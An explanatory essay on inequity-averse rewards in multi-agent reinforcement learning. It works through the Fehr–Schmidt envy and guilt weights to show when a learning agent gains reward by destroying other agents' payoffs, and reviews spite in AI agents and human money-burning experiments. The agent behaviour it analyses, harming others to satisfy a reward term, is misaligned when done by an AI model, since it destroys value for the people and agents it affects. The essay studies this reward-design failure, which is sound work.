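# Leveling down: when inequity-averse rewards are satisfied by destroying others' payoffs

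## What an inequity-averse reward is and how it can be satisfied by harm

An inequity-averse reward is a training signal for artificial agents that share an environment. It starts with the reward an agent gets from the environment and subtracts a penalty when the agent gets less than the others, and usually another when it gets more. Researchers adapted the idea from an economic model of human fairness and use it to get self-interested learners to cooperate. The penalty for getting less shrinks when the agent catches up with the leader, but it shrinks just as much when somebody lowers the leader's reward instead.

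Suppose two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Agent A has 10 and agent B has 4. B's reward includes an envy term: B loses α points for every apple by which it trails A, where α is a weight the designer picks. With α = 0.5, B's score is 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1. Suppose B also has a button that destroys six of A's apples. Pressing it takes no points from B. Once B presses it, both agents have 4 apples, the envy penalty falls to zero, and B's score rises from 1 to 4. B has no more apples than before, and the total has fallen from 14 to 8.

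B would have scored higher, 10, by picking six apples of its own. So the reward does not favor destruction when B can just as easily pick apples. But apples may be scarce, or A may reach them faster, and then pressing the button is the only way left to close the gap. The envy term depends only on the size of the gap, so it drops to zero whether B closes the gap by picking apples or by pressing the button.

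### Why designers add such a penalty

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action. It adjusts its policy, the rule that maps its observations to actions, to increase the discounted total of its rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in one environment, and what happens next depends on all of their actions. The payoff from the environment, such as 1 for an apple, is the extrinsic reward. Any reward the designer adds to it is an intrinsic reward.

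Agents that each maximize their own extrinsic reward can do badly as a group. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, describe a sequential social dilemma as a game, played over many steps, in which everyone ends up with less when each agent follows its individually best policy than when they all cooperate. A single defector, however, could exploit the others' cooperation. In Commons Harvest, one of the standard test games, agents must leave some apples uneaten so that the stock can regrow. In Clean Up, some agent must clean a river without being rewarded for it, or the apples stop growing. Independent learners fail to cooperate in both games, which makes it appealing to add an intrinsic reward that depends on how the other agents are doing. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*,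 brought inequity aversion into games of this kind, and it remains a common choice. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) compares its new method with two representative fairness methods, one of which is inequity aversion.

Adding a term to a reward is an older practice than inequity-averse rewards, and it has a well-known safe form. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the classical setting of reward shaping, in which the agent trains on the task reward plus an auxiliary term, but the designer judges it by the task reward alone. The auxiliary term should speed up learning without changing the goal, but it does not always do so. In the standard cautionary example, from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress toward a goal, and it learned to ride in circles to collect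 that reward repeatedly.

The remedy came a year later. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that the extra term leaves the optimal policy unchanged if it has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s and s′ are the states before and after a step, γ is the discount factor, and Φ, the potential, is any fixed function of the state. Added up over an episode, the intermediate values of Φ cancel. If Φ is zero at the end, what remains is −Φ of the starting state, the same constant whatever the agent did, so riding in circles earns nothing extra. They also proved a converse: any other added term may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment.

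An envy penalty in this potential-based form would be harmless but useless. Let Φ be −α times the gap between A and B, with the apple counts as part of the state. At α = 0.5 the starting potential is −3, so B collects a discounted total of 3 extra points over the episode whether or not it presses the button. B therefore has no new reason to destroy anything or to cooperate. Bahrpeyma reports that, with several learners, potential-based shaping leaves the game's Nash equilibria unchanged (the combinations of policies from which no agent gains by departing alone). It therefore cannot remove a bad equilibrium, which is what the designer hopes to do in a social dilemma.

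Designers who use an inequity-averse reward therefore give up this protection on purpose. Hughes and colleagues attribute the benefit to "changing the effective payoff structure experienced by agents". The penalty recurs at every step while the gap lasts and doesn't cancel out, so a different set of behaviors becomes optimal. The designer hopes that this set includes restraint and river-cleaning, but the theorem no longer guarantees anything about what else it includes.

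### The Fehr–Schmidt utility

The formula goes back to 1999, when Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, set out to explain some conflicting results from laboratory experiments. People turn down insulting offers at a cost to themselves, and pay to punish free riders, yet in competitive markets nearly everyone behaves as if purely selfish. Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes. For two players, i and j, with payoffs xᵢ and xⱼ, player i's utility is

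Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

The first term, xᵢ, is player i's own payoff. The α term represents envy and applies only when the other player has more. The β term represents guilt and applies only when player i has more. Researchers call these disadvantageous and advantageous inequity aversion, respectively.

Rearranging makes the trouble easier to see. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) writes the same utility in two pieces:

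- when behind or level, Uᵢ = (1 + αᵢ)xᵢ − αᵢxⱼ
- when ahead, Uᵢ = (1 − βᵢ)xᵢ + βᵢxⱼ

A player places a positive weight on the other's payoff when ahead, which gives it some reason to help, and a negative weight when behind. In the apple case, each apple B picks adds 1.5 points to B's score, and each apple A loses adds 0.5. B gains more from A's losses when α is higher.

For N players, i compares itself with each of the others in turn and averages:

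Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over everyone except i. Dividing by N − 1 keeps the weight of inequality, relative to the player's own payoff, from growing with the size of the group. In a group of five, then, B loses α/4 for each apple by which each better-off agent leads it. The comparison is also what Fehr and Schmidt call self-centered. Player i minds the gaps between itself and others and is indifferent to gaps among the others.

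The formula needs adjusting for a game of many steps because agents receive their rewards at different moments. Eating an apple now does not make an agent richer than one that ate an apple a second ago. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards, which are decaying running totals of the form e(t) = γλ · e(t − 1) + r(t), where r(t) is the extrinsic reward at step t and λ sets how fast old rewards fade. The envy and guilt terms use e in place of x.

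Fehr and Schmidt assumed that the weight β is no larger than the weight α because, they argued, people mind being behind more than being ahead. They cited survey evidence for this from Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman (1989) and saw it as a case of the loss aversion known from other domains.

Fehr and Schmidt also required β to be at least 0 and below 1. A negative β would describe someone who enjoys being ahead. They believed such people exist but left them out because they have virtually no effect on the equilibria of the experiments under study. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. They kept β below 1 because at β = 1 the player would be ready to throw the dollar away just to shrink the lead, which they found very implausible.

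Fehr and Schmidt placed no upper bound on α, the weight a player puts on being behind. A player with α = 4 who is behind is willing to give up one dollar if doing so costs the better-off player 1.25 dollars. They thought behavior in bargaining and public goods experiments suggested that at least some people have weights that high.

These limits cap β, which rules out agents that destroy their own payoff to become equal, but they set no corresponding cap on α to rule out agents that destroy someone else's. This may well be right as a description of laboratory subjects, since people do sometimes pay to hurt those who have more. But a designer who copies the limits into a reward function copies judgments about human beings, none of which was chosen to keep an artificial agent from doing damage.

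### Leveling down

Leveling down means reducing a gap between agents by lowering the better-off agent's payoff without raising anyone's own payoff. Pressing the apple button is a pure case, but stealing the six apples would not be, because B would then have them.

Punishment is harder to classify. Suppose A has 10 apples because it has been stripping a shared orchard, and a fine teaches A to stop. On the day of the fine, A is poorer and nobody is richer. Over the season the orchard recovers, and everyone, including A, may be richer. The same fine is leveling down over a short horizon and deterrence over a long one. Defenders of the envy term rely on the long-run effect. Hughes and colleagues argue that cooperators who fall behind acquire a motive to sanction the defectors who got ahead of them. But agents who fall behind have this motive whether or not the agent ahead did anything wrong.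 Fehr and Schmidt chose not to model intentions explicitly, to keep their theory tractable, and the penalty in a learning agent depends only on totals. An agent that is ahead through luck or greater skill, or because it started nearer the trees, draws the same envy as one that cheated.

The term "leveling down" comes from moral philosophy. In *Equality or Priority?*, a 1991 lecture, Parfit (1995) considered the view that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. On this view, removing inequality must be in one way a change for the better, even if it happens because a disaster ruins the better off and helps no one. Blinding the sighted would be in one way an improvement, though it did nothing for the blind. Parfit called the objection to these implications the Levelling Down Objection. Most egalitarians also care about welfare and agree that leveling down would be wrong,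 so the objector must hold that nothing about it is good. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, replied that the objection gets its force from a principle he calls the Slogan, that one situation cannot be better or worse than another in any respect if there is no one for whom it is better or worse. He rejects the Slogan, partly because it rules out the view that sinners ought not to fare better than saints. He accepts that a world where all are blind is better in one respect than a world where some are, but denies that anyone should bring it about: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) answered that the objection does not depend on such a sweeping principle, and judged it forceful but not decisive. He preferred the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, which implies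 that leveling down is not good in any way.

An envy term goes further than anything Temkin defends. He holds that equality achieved by loss is good in one respect, but that the loss in welfare outweighs the gain in equality. B's score has nothing to offset that gain, because it counts A's lost apples only as a reduction in the envy penalty. Whenever B is behind, α is positive, and destroying A's apples doesn't reduce B's own payoff, pressing the button raises B's score overall.

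### How this differs from spite

Spite is one possible motive for leveling down. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. The definition comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict involving advanced AI systems. It excludes agents that punish only to deter. Examples of spite in the paper are a general wish to harm others, vengefulness toward those who seem to have broken a norm, and hostility to a particular group.

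By the letter of this definition, an agent that has fully taken on an envy penalty probably counts, because while B is behind, each apple A loses is worth something to B in itself. But the motive is far narrower than general spite, since it applies only to those who are ahead and ends at parity. B gains nothing by harming an agent C with 2 apples, because B is already ahead of C. And if the button destroyed all ten of A's apples rather than six, the last four would bring B no further relief. With a guilt weight of β = 0.25, they would lower B's reward by a point, from 4 to 3. That is still more than the 1 B started with, so a mild guilt term would not stop B from pressing the button if it could only destroy all ten. General spite would make harm to both A and C worth something, down to the last apple.

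If β is negative, a case Fehr and Schmidt set aside, the same formula produces something close to general spite, because any increase in the other player's payoff lowers the agent's reward whether the agent is behind or ahead. Negative values of β had little effect on equilibrium in their experiments, but they could matter a good deal in training. Macé and colleagues warn that selecting agents for the highest score in a group, instead of for a high absolute score, may itself select for spite, because harming the others is a direct way to come first.

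Their main reason for concern is conflict that harms both sides. Agents that are unsure how hard a counterpart will bargain sometimes risk a fight, and the losses they expect from fighting are part of what restrains them. A spiteful agent expects to lose less, since it values some of the destruction, and it values victory more, since the loser ends up with less. Suppose a fight would destroy three of A's apples and three of B's. A selfish B counts this as a loss of 3. A generally spiteful B, whose score is its own apples minus A's, counts no loss because its score stays at −6.

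Envy falls between the two. With α = 1, if each side loses three apples in a fight, the gap stays the same and B's score drops from −2 to −5, the same drop of 3 that a selfish agent would have. But if A loses six apples and B loses three, B's score stays at −2. So the Center's argument applies only partly to an envious agent, because mutual destruction lowers its score less when the richer side loses more.

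Macé and colleagues add that spite does not by definition increase the expected harm from conflict. One reason may be that other agents give in more readily to an opponent they believe will bear large losses, which is also one of the ways Macé and colleagues think spite could arise in training. They focus on motives rather than particular harmful policies because agents will generally work to preserve their preferences, so a preference formed in training may last when other parts of the agent's behavior change.

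## Calculating from the two weights when harm pays

Pressing the button that destroyed A's apples didn't reduce B's own payoff, so any positive envy weight made it worth pressing. Harming another agent usually does reduce the attacker's payoff, if only because it takes time. Whether B does it then depends on how much A loses for each unit of payoff B gives up.

### The price of harm

Let B trail A by D points, and let B pay c to lower A's payoff by d. Assume for now that D is large enough that B does not end up ahead. B's own payoff falls by c, and the gap closes by d − c, because both agents lose something. B's score changes by

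−c + α(d − c),

which is positive when

d/c > (1 + α)/α.

The left side is the damage ratio, which is what A loses divided by what B gives up. The right side is the break-even ratio. Fehr and Schmidt's player with α = 4, who would give up one dollar to reduce a richer player's payoff by 1.25 dollars, breaks even exactly. The exchange narrows the gap by only 25 cents, but at α = 4 that is worth a dollar to the player.

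The break-even damage ratio, the number of points destroyed per point given up, is 11 at α = 0.1, 3 at α = 0.5, 2 at α = 1 and 1.2 at α = 5. It never reaches 1, because giving up one point to destroy one point leaves the gap unchanged. But it is finite for every positive envy weight α, so any such weight makes harm worthwhile at some damage ratio. A designer therefore cannot tell from α alone whether a reward is safe. If R is the highest damage ratio the environment offers, α must be below 1/(R − 1). If the agent can destroy others' points without giving up any of its own, no positive α is low enough.

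In the games that Hughes and colleagues used, an agent can fire a beam that makes it lose 1 point and takes 50 from the agent it hits. With only two agents, harm at that ratio increases the attacker's inequity-averse reward for any α above 1/49, or about 0.02. Their strongest results came at α = 5 and β = 0.05.

The value of c should include whatever B gives up to do the harm. If B could have eaten an apple in the step it spends firing, firing leaves it 2 points worse off than eating, and the break-even α doubles to about 0.04, still far below 5.

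In *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2004) write the Fehr–Schmidt utility with α no higher than 1, a cap that Fehr and Schmidt rejected. If a designer adopted the cap, an agent that is behind would gain from harm only when each point it gave up destroyed more than two of the other's points. This would help where each point given up destroys few of the other's, but it makes no difference where one point destroys fifty.

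### Guilt as a brake on overshoot

A fine of 50 is often much larger than the gap it closes. When D is smaller than d − c, the harm overshoots: A drops from above B to below it, and the guilt term begins to count. B pays c, sheds the envy penalty on the whole lead D, and takes on guilt for now being ahead by d − c − D. Its score changes by

−c + αD − β(d − c − D),

which is positive when

D > (c + β(d − c))/(α + β).

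With c = 1 and d = 50, harming A raises the agent's inequity-averse reward once A leads by about 0.7 if α = 5 and β = 0.05. The lead must exceed 24.6 if α = β = 5, and 48.7 if α = 0.05 and β = 5. These thresholds are calculated from the formula, not measured in trained agents, and they don't account for anything A might do in return.

The first result means that a lead of a single apple is enough for firing to raise B's score. Suppose A has 11 points and B has 10, with α = 5 and β = 0.05. B's score is 10 − 5 = 5. Firing takes 1 point from B and 50 from A, leaving B with 9 and A with −39. B's envy penalty is now zero and its guilt penalty for leading by 48 is 0.05 × 48 = 2.4, so its score rises by 1.6 to 9 − 2.4 = 6.6.

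Raising β moves the threshold toward d − c, which is 49 here, but never past it as long as the damage ratio d/c exceeds 1 + 1/α. Once A leads by 49 or more, the fine no longer leaves A behind, so β has no effect and only the damage ratio matters. Guilt can therefore protect an agent only when its lead is small. With β below 1, as Fehr and Schmidt assumed, and α = 5, the threshold cannot rise above 8.3, so a lead between 8.3 and 49 is unprotected too.

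Overshoot happens because the harm comes in a fixed amount. If B could lower A's payoff one point at a time, it would stop at parity even with β = 0, because further damage would reduce B's own payoff without relieving any envy.

### A group of five

With more agents, B averages its comparisons, which changes when harm pays. Mohamed and colleagues simplify the arithmetic by writing inequity aversion as a set of weights on the agents' outcomes. For each agent that is ahead of it, B puts a weight of −α/(N − 1) on that agent's outcome and adds α/(N − 1) to the weight on its own. For each agent that is behind, B shifts β/(N − 1) of weight from its own outcome to that agent's.

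Suppose there are five agents, with α = 5 and β = 0.05. A is far ahead, by at least 49 points, and the other three are level with B. If B pays 1 to fine A 50:

- B's lost point counts as 6: the point itself, plus 1.25 for each of the four agents against whom B has just lost ground.
- A's loss of 50 is worth 50 × 1.25 = 62.5 to B.

The fine therefore raises B's score by 56.5. One more apple would raise it by about 2.2. That is 1 for the apple plus 1.25 for narrowing the gap with A, minus a small guilt penalty for moving further ahead of the other three. So B values the fine more than 25 times as highly as an apple, even though the fine leaves the group 51 points worse off.

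The same reasoning gives the price of harm for an agent that is level with or behind everyone else in a group of N:

d/c > (N − 1)(1 + α)/α.

A larger group gives A some protection, because the minimum loss B must inflict per point it gives up, if harming A is to raise B's inequity-averse reward, grows in proportion to the number of other agents. At α = 5, that minimum is 1.2 points in a pair and 4.8 in a group of five. For the 1-for-50 fine, the break-even α rises from 0.02 in a pair to 4/46, or about 0.09, in a group of five. Even so, a small lead can be enough to make A a target. At α = 5 and β = 0.05, the fine raises B's reward once A leads the other four by about 4.2 points, even though it leaves A about 45 points behind B.

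The threshold at which harm pays also depends on B's rank. Suppose B is in second place and the other three trail it by a few points. Spending a point now puts B further behind only A, and it slightly reduces B's guilt toward the three below. B breaks even when each point it spends destroys about 1.8 of A's points, down from 4.8. This threshold is lowest for the runner-up, and a higher guilt weight lowers the runner-up's threshold further.

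These results assume that B compares itself with each agent separately, which gives it a motive to harm only those who are ahead of it. In Bolton and Ockenfels's model, a player instead compares itself with the group as a whole. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, point out that a player below the average would then like to reduce anyone's income, including that of someone much poorer. A designer could replace B's four comparisons with a single one, against the average of the others. If B were far enough below that average, fining A would still be worth 56.5 to it, but so would fining the poorest agent in the group.

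### What smoothing changes

The calculations so far treat payoffs as final totals. A learning agent in a game of many steps compares smoothed rewards, which affects both thresholds.

A fine of 50 lowers A's smoothed reward by 50 in the first step, 50γλ in the next, 50(γλ)² in the one after, and so on. Each of these reductions relieves B's envy, but the fee lowers B's extrinsic reward only once. If the two agents earn equal rewards afterwards and A stays ahead, the total discounted relief is 1/(1 − γ²λ) times the relief in the first step. With illustrative values of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this factor is about 14.5, which lowers the break-even α for two agents facing the 1-for-50 fine from 0.02 to about 0.0014.

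Smoothing also limits how far ahead an agent can get. An agent that eats an apple at every step has a smoothed reward of at most 1/(1 − γλ), which is about 17 at the same values. A lead from apples alone could then never reach 49, so every fine against such a leader would overshoot and cause guilt. At α = β = 5, harm would pay only if the lead exceeded about 24.5, so it would never pay against an agent that was ahead only because it had eaten more. At α = 5 and β = 0.05, the required lead would be about half an apple. However, an agent that has just lost 50 points to a fine can trail by 50 or more, and guilt would then not restrain it from retaliating.

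### A map of the weights

A notation from economics makes reward designs easier to compare. *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) describes a player by the weight it puts on the other player's payoff, which is σ when the player is behind and ρ when it is ahead. The player's own payoff gets the remaining weight, 1 − σ or 1 − ρ. The Fehr–Schmidt utility has this form, with σ = −α and ρ = β. Charness and Rabin built the notation to find out which weights people have, but it works equally well for sorting reward functions.

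An agent that is ahead gives to the other when β exceeds 1/2 and throws away, or burns, its own payoff when β exceeds 1. Burning is also leveling down, but the better-off agent does it to itself. The table gives the results for two agents.

| Weights | σ and ρ | Gives when ahead? | Pays to harm when behind? | Overshoots? | Burns its own payoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy only (α > 0, β = 0) | σ < 0, ρ = 0 | No | Yes, above the price of harm | Yes, once D exceeds c/α | No |
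| Guilt only (α = 0, β > 0) | σ = 0, ρ > 0 | If β > 1/2 | No | No | If β > 1 |
| Envy above guilt (α > β > 0) | σ < 0 < ρ | If β > 1/2 | Yes, above the price of harm | Yes, even at small leads if β and c are small | If β > 1 |
| Guilt above envy (β > α > 0) | σ < 0 < ρ | If β > 1/2 | Yes, above the price of harm | Only if D is more than half of d − c | If β > 1 |
| Liking to be ahead (α > 0 > β) | σ < 0, ρ < 0 | No | Yes, and possibly when level or ahead too | Yes, and gains from it | No |

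Giving takes a higher β in a group than between two players. Fehr and Schmidt note that when the richest of n players gives a dollar to one of the others, its average lead falls by n/(n − 1) dollars. Giving therefore requires β above (n − 1)/n, which is 0.8 in a group of five. The threshold for burning money stays at 1. A designer who raises β to encourage giving in a large group therefore has little room before the agent starts destroying its own payoff. The setting α = β = 5, which did fairly well at limiting overshoot, is far above that threshold.

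Charness and Rabin call preferences with σ < 0 < ρ < 1 difference aversion, which covers the two middle rows as long as β is below 1. They call preferences with σ ≤ ρ ≤ 0 competitive. This class includes the last row if α is at least as large as |β|, and it includes envy alone as a boundary case. Their third class, social-welfare preferences, has 1 ≥ ρ ≥ σ > 0, so the player values the other's payoff even when behind, though no more than when ahead. An agent with these preferences never gains from another's loss, so it would not give up any of its own payoff to cause one. The Fehr–Schmidt formula would need a negative α to represent these preferences, so positive weights cannot produce them.

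Charness and Rabin also include a reciprocity parameter θ, which lowers both weights when the other player has misbehaved. With σ = 0 and θ = 0.5, B would ignore a leader that had done nothing wrong but would harm one that had misbehaved whenever the damage ratio exceeded 3. The Fehr–Schmidt utility cannot make this distinction. To use θ, a designer has to define misbehavior, which Charness and Rabin say their simple model leaves underspecified.

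Whether harm pays in the last row depends heavily on the cost of punishment, so the row deserves more caution than Fehr and Schmidt gave it. They argued that a player who likes being ahead would pay to harm those below it only if |β| were implausibly large. By their formula, |β| must be at least 0.75 with four players and punishment that costs 0.2 per point of damage. With five players and a fine that costs 0.02 per point, it need only be about 0.08. The formula ignores that paying also shrinks the punisher's lead over the other players, and including this raises the second figure to about 0.09. At that cost, a slight taste for being ahead, harmless in their experiments, would be enough to make a leading agent fire on those behind it.

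### Bargaining and breakdown

An agent can also level down by refusing a deal. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share s of a surplus of 1 and proposes to keep 1 − s. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any share above zero.

For an envious responder, accepting less than half is worth s − α(1 − 2s), and refusing is worth 0. It therefore prefers breakdown to any share below

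α/(1 + 2α).

Refusing an offer meets the same condition for harm as before. The responder gives up s to destroy 1 − s, and the damage ratio (1 − s)/s exceeds (1 + α)/α exactly when s is below the acceptance threshold. The threshold rises quickly at first as α increases. Fehr and Schmidt give 0.2 for α = 1/3 and 0.3 for α = 0.75. It is about 0.45 at α = 5 and approaches one half as α grows. If β is above 1, the responder also refuses offers that are too generous. With α = β = 5, it would accept only shares between about 0.45 and 0.56, so it would refuse 60% of the surplus and get nothing.

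Fehr and Schmidt show that a proposer who knows α, and whose own guilt weight is below 1/2, offers exactly the responder's acceptance threshold. The responder accepts, so none of the surplus is lost, and because of its envy it gets 45% instead of almost nothing. To an observer, this looks like fairness without any loss.

The loss appears when the proposer is unsure whom it faces. Suppose a selfish proposer thinks that the responder has α = 5 with probability p and is otherwise selfish. Offering about 0.45 is safe and leaves the proposer about 0.55. Offering almost nothing leaves the proposer nearly the whole surplus, but only with probability 1 − p. The proposer therefore makes the low offer whenever p is below about 0.45, and the talks then break down with probability p. In this example, breakdowns are most frequent when p is just below that threshold, because envious responders are then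 common but proposers still make the low offer.

Competition among responders can stop B from preventing an unequal outcome by refusing. Fehr and Schmidt consider a proposer who faces several responders and needs only one to accept. If another responder is going to accept, B does better to accept as well. Even if all the others refuse, B has less reason to refuse than it would have alone with the proposer. With five responders, B compares itself with five other players, so its envy of the proposer carries only a fifth of the weight. For α = 5 and β = 0.05, the smallest share B will accept then drops from 0.45 to 0.34. If even one responder has no envy, the only equilibrium outcome is that the proposer offers zero and the offer is accepted.

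The envy remains, however, and it matters again once a single player can end the deal. Fehr and Schmidt describe a market in which several proposers compete for one responder. The proposers bid against each other until the responder gets the whole surplus, however envious they are. Fehr and Schmidt then add a final stage in which the winning proposer may withdraw its offer, leaving everyone with nothing. A selfish proposer would have no reason to withdraw, but a sufficiently envious one might. A test in which agents cannot affect the gap is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if they could.

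### Punishment that nobody has to carry out

The main argument for the envy term is that it makes punishment credible. Fehr and Schmidt derive this for a public-goods game in which each of n players has an endowment y and decides how much to contribute to a common pool. Every point in the pool returns a to each player, where a is between 1/n and 1, so contributing raises the group's total payoff but lowers the contributor's own.

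When players cannot punish each other, envy makes cooperation harder. A player with a + β < 1 never contributes. The others can keep contributing alongside k such free riders only if, for every contributor,

k/(n − 1) < (a + β − 1)/(α + β).

The right side shrinks as α grows, because a contributor with a high α suffers more from being behind the free riders. With a = 0.5 and β = 0.8, a group of seven can tolerate one free rider if α = 0.8, but the group would need 21 members to tolerate one if α = 5. In this game, envy therefore adds nothing to cooperation unless the envious player can lower a free rider's payoff.

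Fehr and Schmidt then add a second stage, in which players see the contributions and can pay κ to take a point from another player. (κ is the inverse of the damage ratio.) Suppose that m players are what they call conditionally cooperative enforcers, and that everyone else is selfish. An enforcer must satisfy two conditions. The first, a + β ≥ 1, means that it is willing to contribute if the others do. The second is

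κ < α / [(n − 1)(1 + α) − (m − 1)(α + β)],

which means that it would rather punish a free rider than let it stay ahead. With one enforcer, this reduces to the price of harm in a group of n. If the conditions hold, there is an equilibrium in which everyone contributes, up to the full endowment, including the players who care only about themselves.

For example, suppose four players have 10 points each, with a = 0.4 and κ = 0.2, and one of them is an enforcer with α = 2 and β = 0.6.

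1. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 16.
2. If one selfish player keeps its 10 points, it gets 22 and the others get 12. The enforcer is now 10 behind, and its score is about 5.3.
3. The enforcer pays 2.5 to take 12.5 from the free rider. Both end up with 9.5. The enforcer is now 2.5 behind each of the other two contributors, but its score has risen to about 6.2.

The enforcer is better off punishing, so the threat is credible. The free rider can work this out beforehand, so it compares 9.5 with 16 and contributes, which leaves the enforcer with nobody to punish. The group would lose 15 points if the enforcer punished, but it loses nothing as long as everyone believes the enforcer would do so.

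This is an advantage of envy over selfishness, since a selfish player would never pay for punishment in the last stage and everyone would know it. But the result depends on more than envy. The strategies call for punishing the player who contributed too little, while the envy term depends only on who is ahead. These are the same player in this game because everyone starts with the same endowment and can get ahead only by contributing less. The result also depends on which equilibrium the players reach. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge a range of equilibria, down to one in which nobody contributes, but they expect people to settle on full contribution because it is symmetric and efficient.

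The first condition, a + β ≥ 1, matters too. An agent with α = 5 and β = 0.05 easily meets the second condition when punishment costs are low, but it meets the first only if a is at least 0.95. At a = 0.4, it would be willing to punish free riders but would also free ride itself unless deterred. The proposition does not cover a group whose only enforcers are agents like this.

The free rider in the example holds back because it foresees the punishment, but people seem to need some experience first. Fehr and Schmidt's 2006 survey describes an experiment in which subjects could choose between an institution that allowed punishment and one that ruled it out. Subjects punished free riders, which drove behavior toward full cooperation, and after that the threat alone was enough. Agents that learn by trial and error depend on such experience even more, because they adjust to past rewards instead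 of reasoning through the game in advance. Some of them have to give up reward to fine others, and some have to be fined, before the threat has any effect. Whether the fines then stop depends on what the agents learn.

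## Deciding whether human data should set the weights

Fehr and Schmidt built their formula to describe people, and designers often defend the envy term by arguing that people mind being behind, so an agent may as well mind it too. This defense assumes that people will pay to make others poorer and that they do so because of inequality. Experiments support the first claim well but the second only in part.

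### Paying to make others poorer

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, gave people a choice much like the button that destroys apples, but charged them for using it. They seated 116 people, mostly students, in anonymous groups of four. Over ten rounds, each subject bet experimental money on a one-in-three chance. Two of the four, chosen by the alphabetical order of their surnames, had 130 units a round to bet instead of 100, and later received a gift of 500 more. By then the favored pair held about £11 each on average and the others about £6. Everyone could see each person's total and who had received the gifts. Each subject then had one chance to destroy as much of the others' money as they liked. They paid 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.25 per unit destroyed, depending on the session, and could not make any money by doing so.

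Even so, 62.5% of the subjects destroyed some of the others' earnings, and the average subject lost 48.7% of their own. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, since the share who destroyed something hardly changed when Zizzo and Oswald dropped the ten subjects who seemed not to have understood the instructions. The richest subjects lost the most. Most subjects cut the earnings of the richest of the other three at least as heavily as those of the second richest, and the second richest at least as heavily as the third. This was true of 81% of subjects in the poorer half of their group and 71% of those in the richer half.

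The choice of targets looks like envy, but the response to price does not. At the four prices, each unit spent destroyed 50, 20, 10 or 4 units of someone else's money. The Fehr–Schmidt formula implies that the poorest member of a group of four gains from burning at a ratio of 10 if α is above 0.43, but at a ratio of 4 only if α is above 3. Under the distribution of α that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, the share of poorest members willing to burn should fall from 70% to 10% between those two prices. But Zizzo and Oswald found no correlation between the price and the decision to burn. Subjects burned less at the highest price, about 525 units on average compared with 940 at the lower ones, though they spent more of their own money doing it, nearly 15% of their earnings.

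The source of the money mattered too. Subjects who had not received gifts targeted gifted money much more than money won by betting, while subjects who had received gifts did the reverse. The Fehr–Schmidt formula treats the two kinds of money alike. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it seems, because the rich were nearly always people who had received gifts, so the regression could barely separate the effect of being rich from the effect of having received a gift.

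Some favored subjects also expected an attack. One, who had received the gift and won the most bets, wrote afterwards, "So I fried them first". In *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, Zizzo (2000) therefore ran a version in which only one randomly chosen subject's decisions took effect, so nobody had a reason to strike first. The results were broadly similar.

The gifts make it hard to tell envy from resentment of an unfair procedure. Dawes, Fowler and colleagues dealt with this in *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007) by having a computer draw everyone's income at random. Subjects in anonymous groups of four saw one another's incomes. For one unit each, they could buy negative tokens, which took three units from another member, or positive tokens, which gave another member three. No one had cooperated or cheated, so subjects had no conduct to punish or reward. During the game,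 68% of subjects cut someone's income at least once, and 74% raised someone's. Above-average earners received 71% of the negative tokens, and below-average earners received 62% of the positive ones. Subjects who reported more anger toward top earners spent more on both kinds of token.

This is the best evidence that people level down because of inequality alone, even when no one has done wrong. The same people also raised the incomes of the poor, which an envy term gives an agent no reason to do.

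However, the Fehr–Schmidt formula does not predict this much cutting. At a damage ratio of 3 in a group of four, the poorest member never gains from buying a negative token, whatever its α. A member with two people ahead gains only if α + β is above 3, and the runner-up only if α + β is above 1.5. The average weights in the best available survey of human estimates add up to about 0.8. Under the formula, a few people with very high weights would buy negative tokens, but far fewer than two-thirds of the subjects. People in this game cared about inequality, but they either cared more than the usual estimates imply or did not compare themselves with others as the formula assumes.

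### Destruction without inequality

If people destroyed others' earnings mainly because of inequality, they should rarely do it when everyone expects to earn the same. Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tested this with 40 students at Tilburg University. The students earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements, and in each round they received one, two or three questionnaires at random. Each student could then destroy up to 80 cents of a partner's earnings. Destruction was free and brought no benefit, and partners stayed together for eight or ten rounds.

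In the open version, where partners could see exactly what the other had done, 8.5% of decisions destroyed money. The share was 39.4% in the hidden version, where each student also lost a random amount of up to €1.60, so victims usually could not tell how much of the damage their partner had caused.

The number of questionnaires a student drew can be used to test whether inequality motivated the destruction. A student who drew one could expect to be poorer than the partner, and a student who drew three could expect to be richer, so an inequity-averse student should destroy most after drawing one and least after drawing three. Abbink and Sadrieh found no such pattern. In the hidden version, destruction was highest after two questionnaires, when a student's earnings matched the partner's expected earnings, although the differences were not statistically significant. With only 40 students, they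 could have missed a modest effect of inequality.

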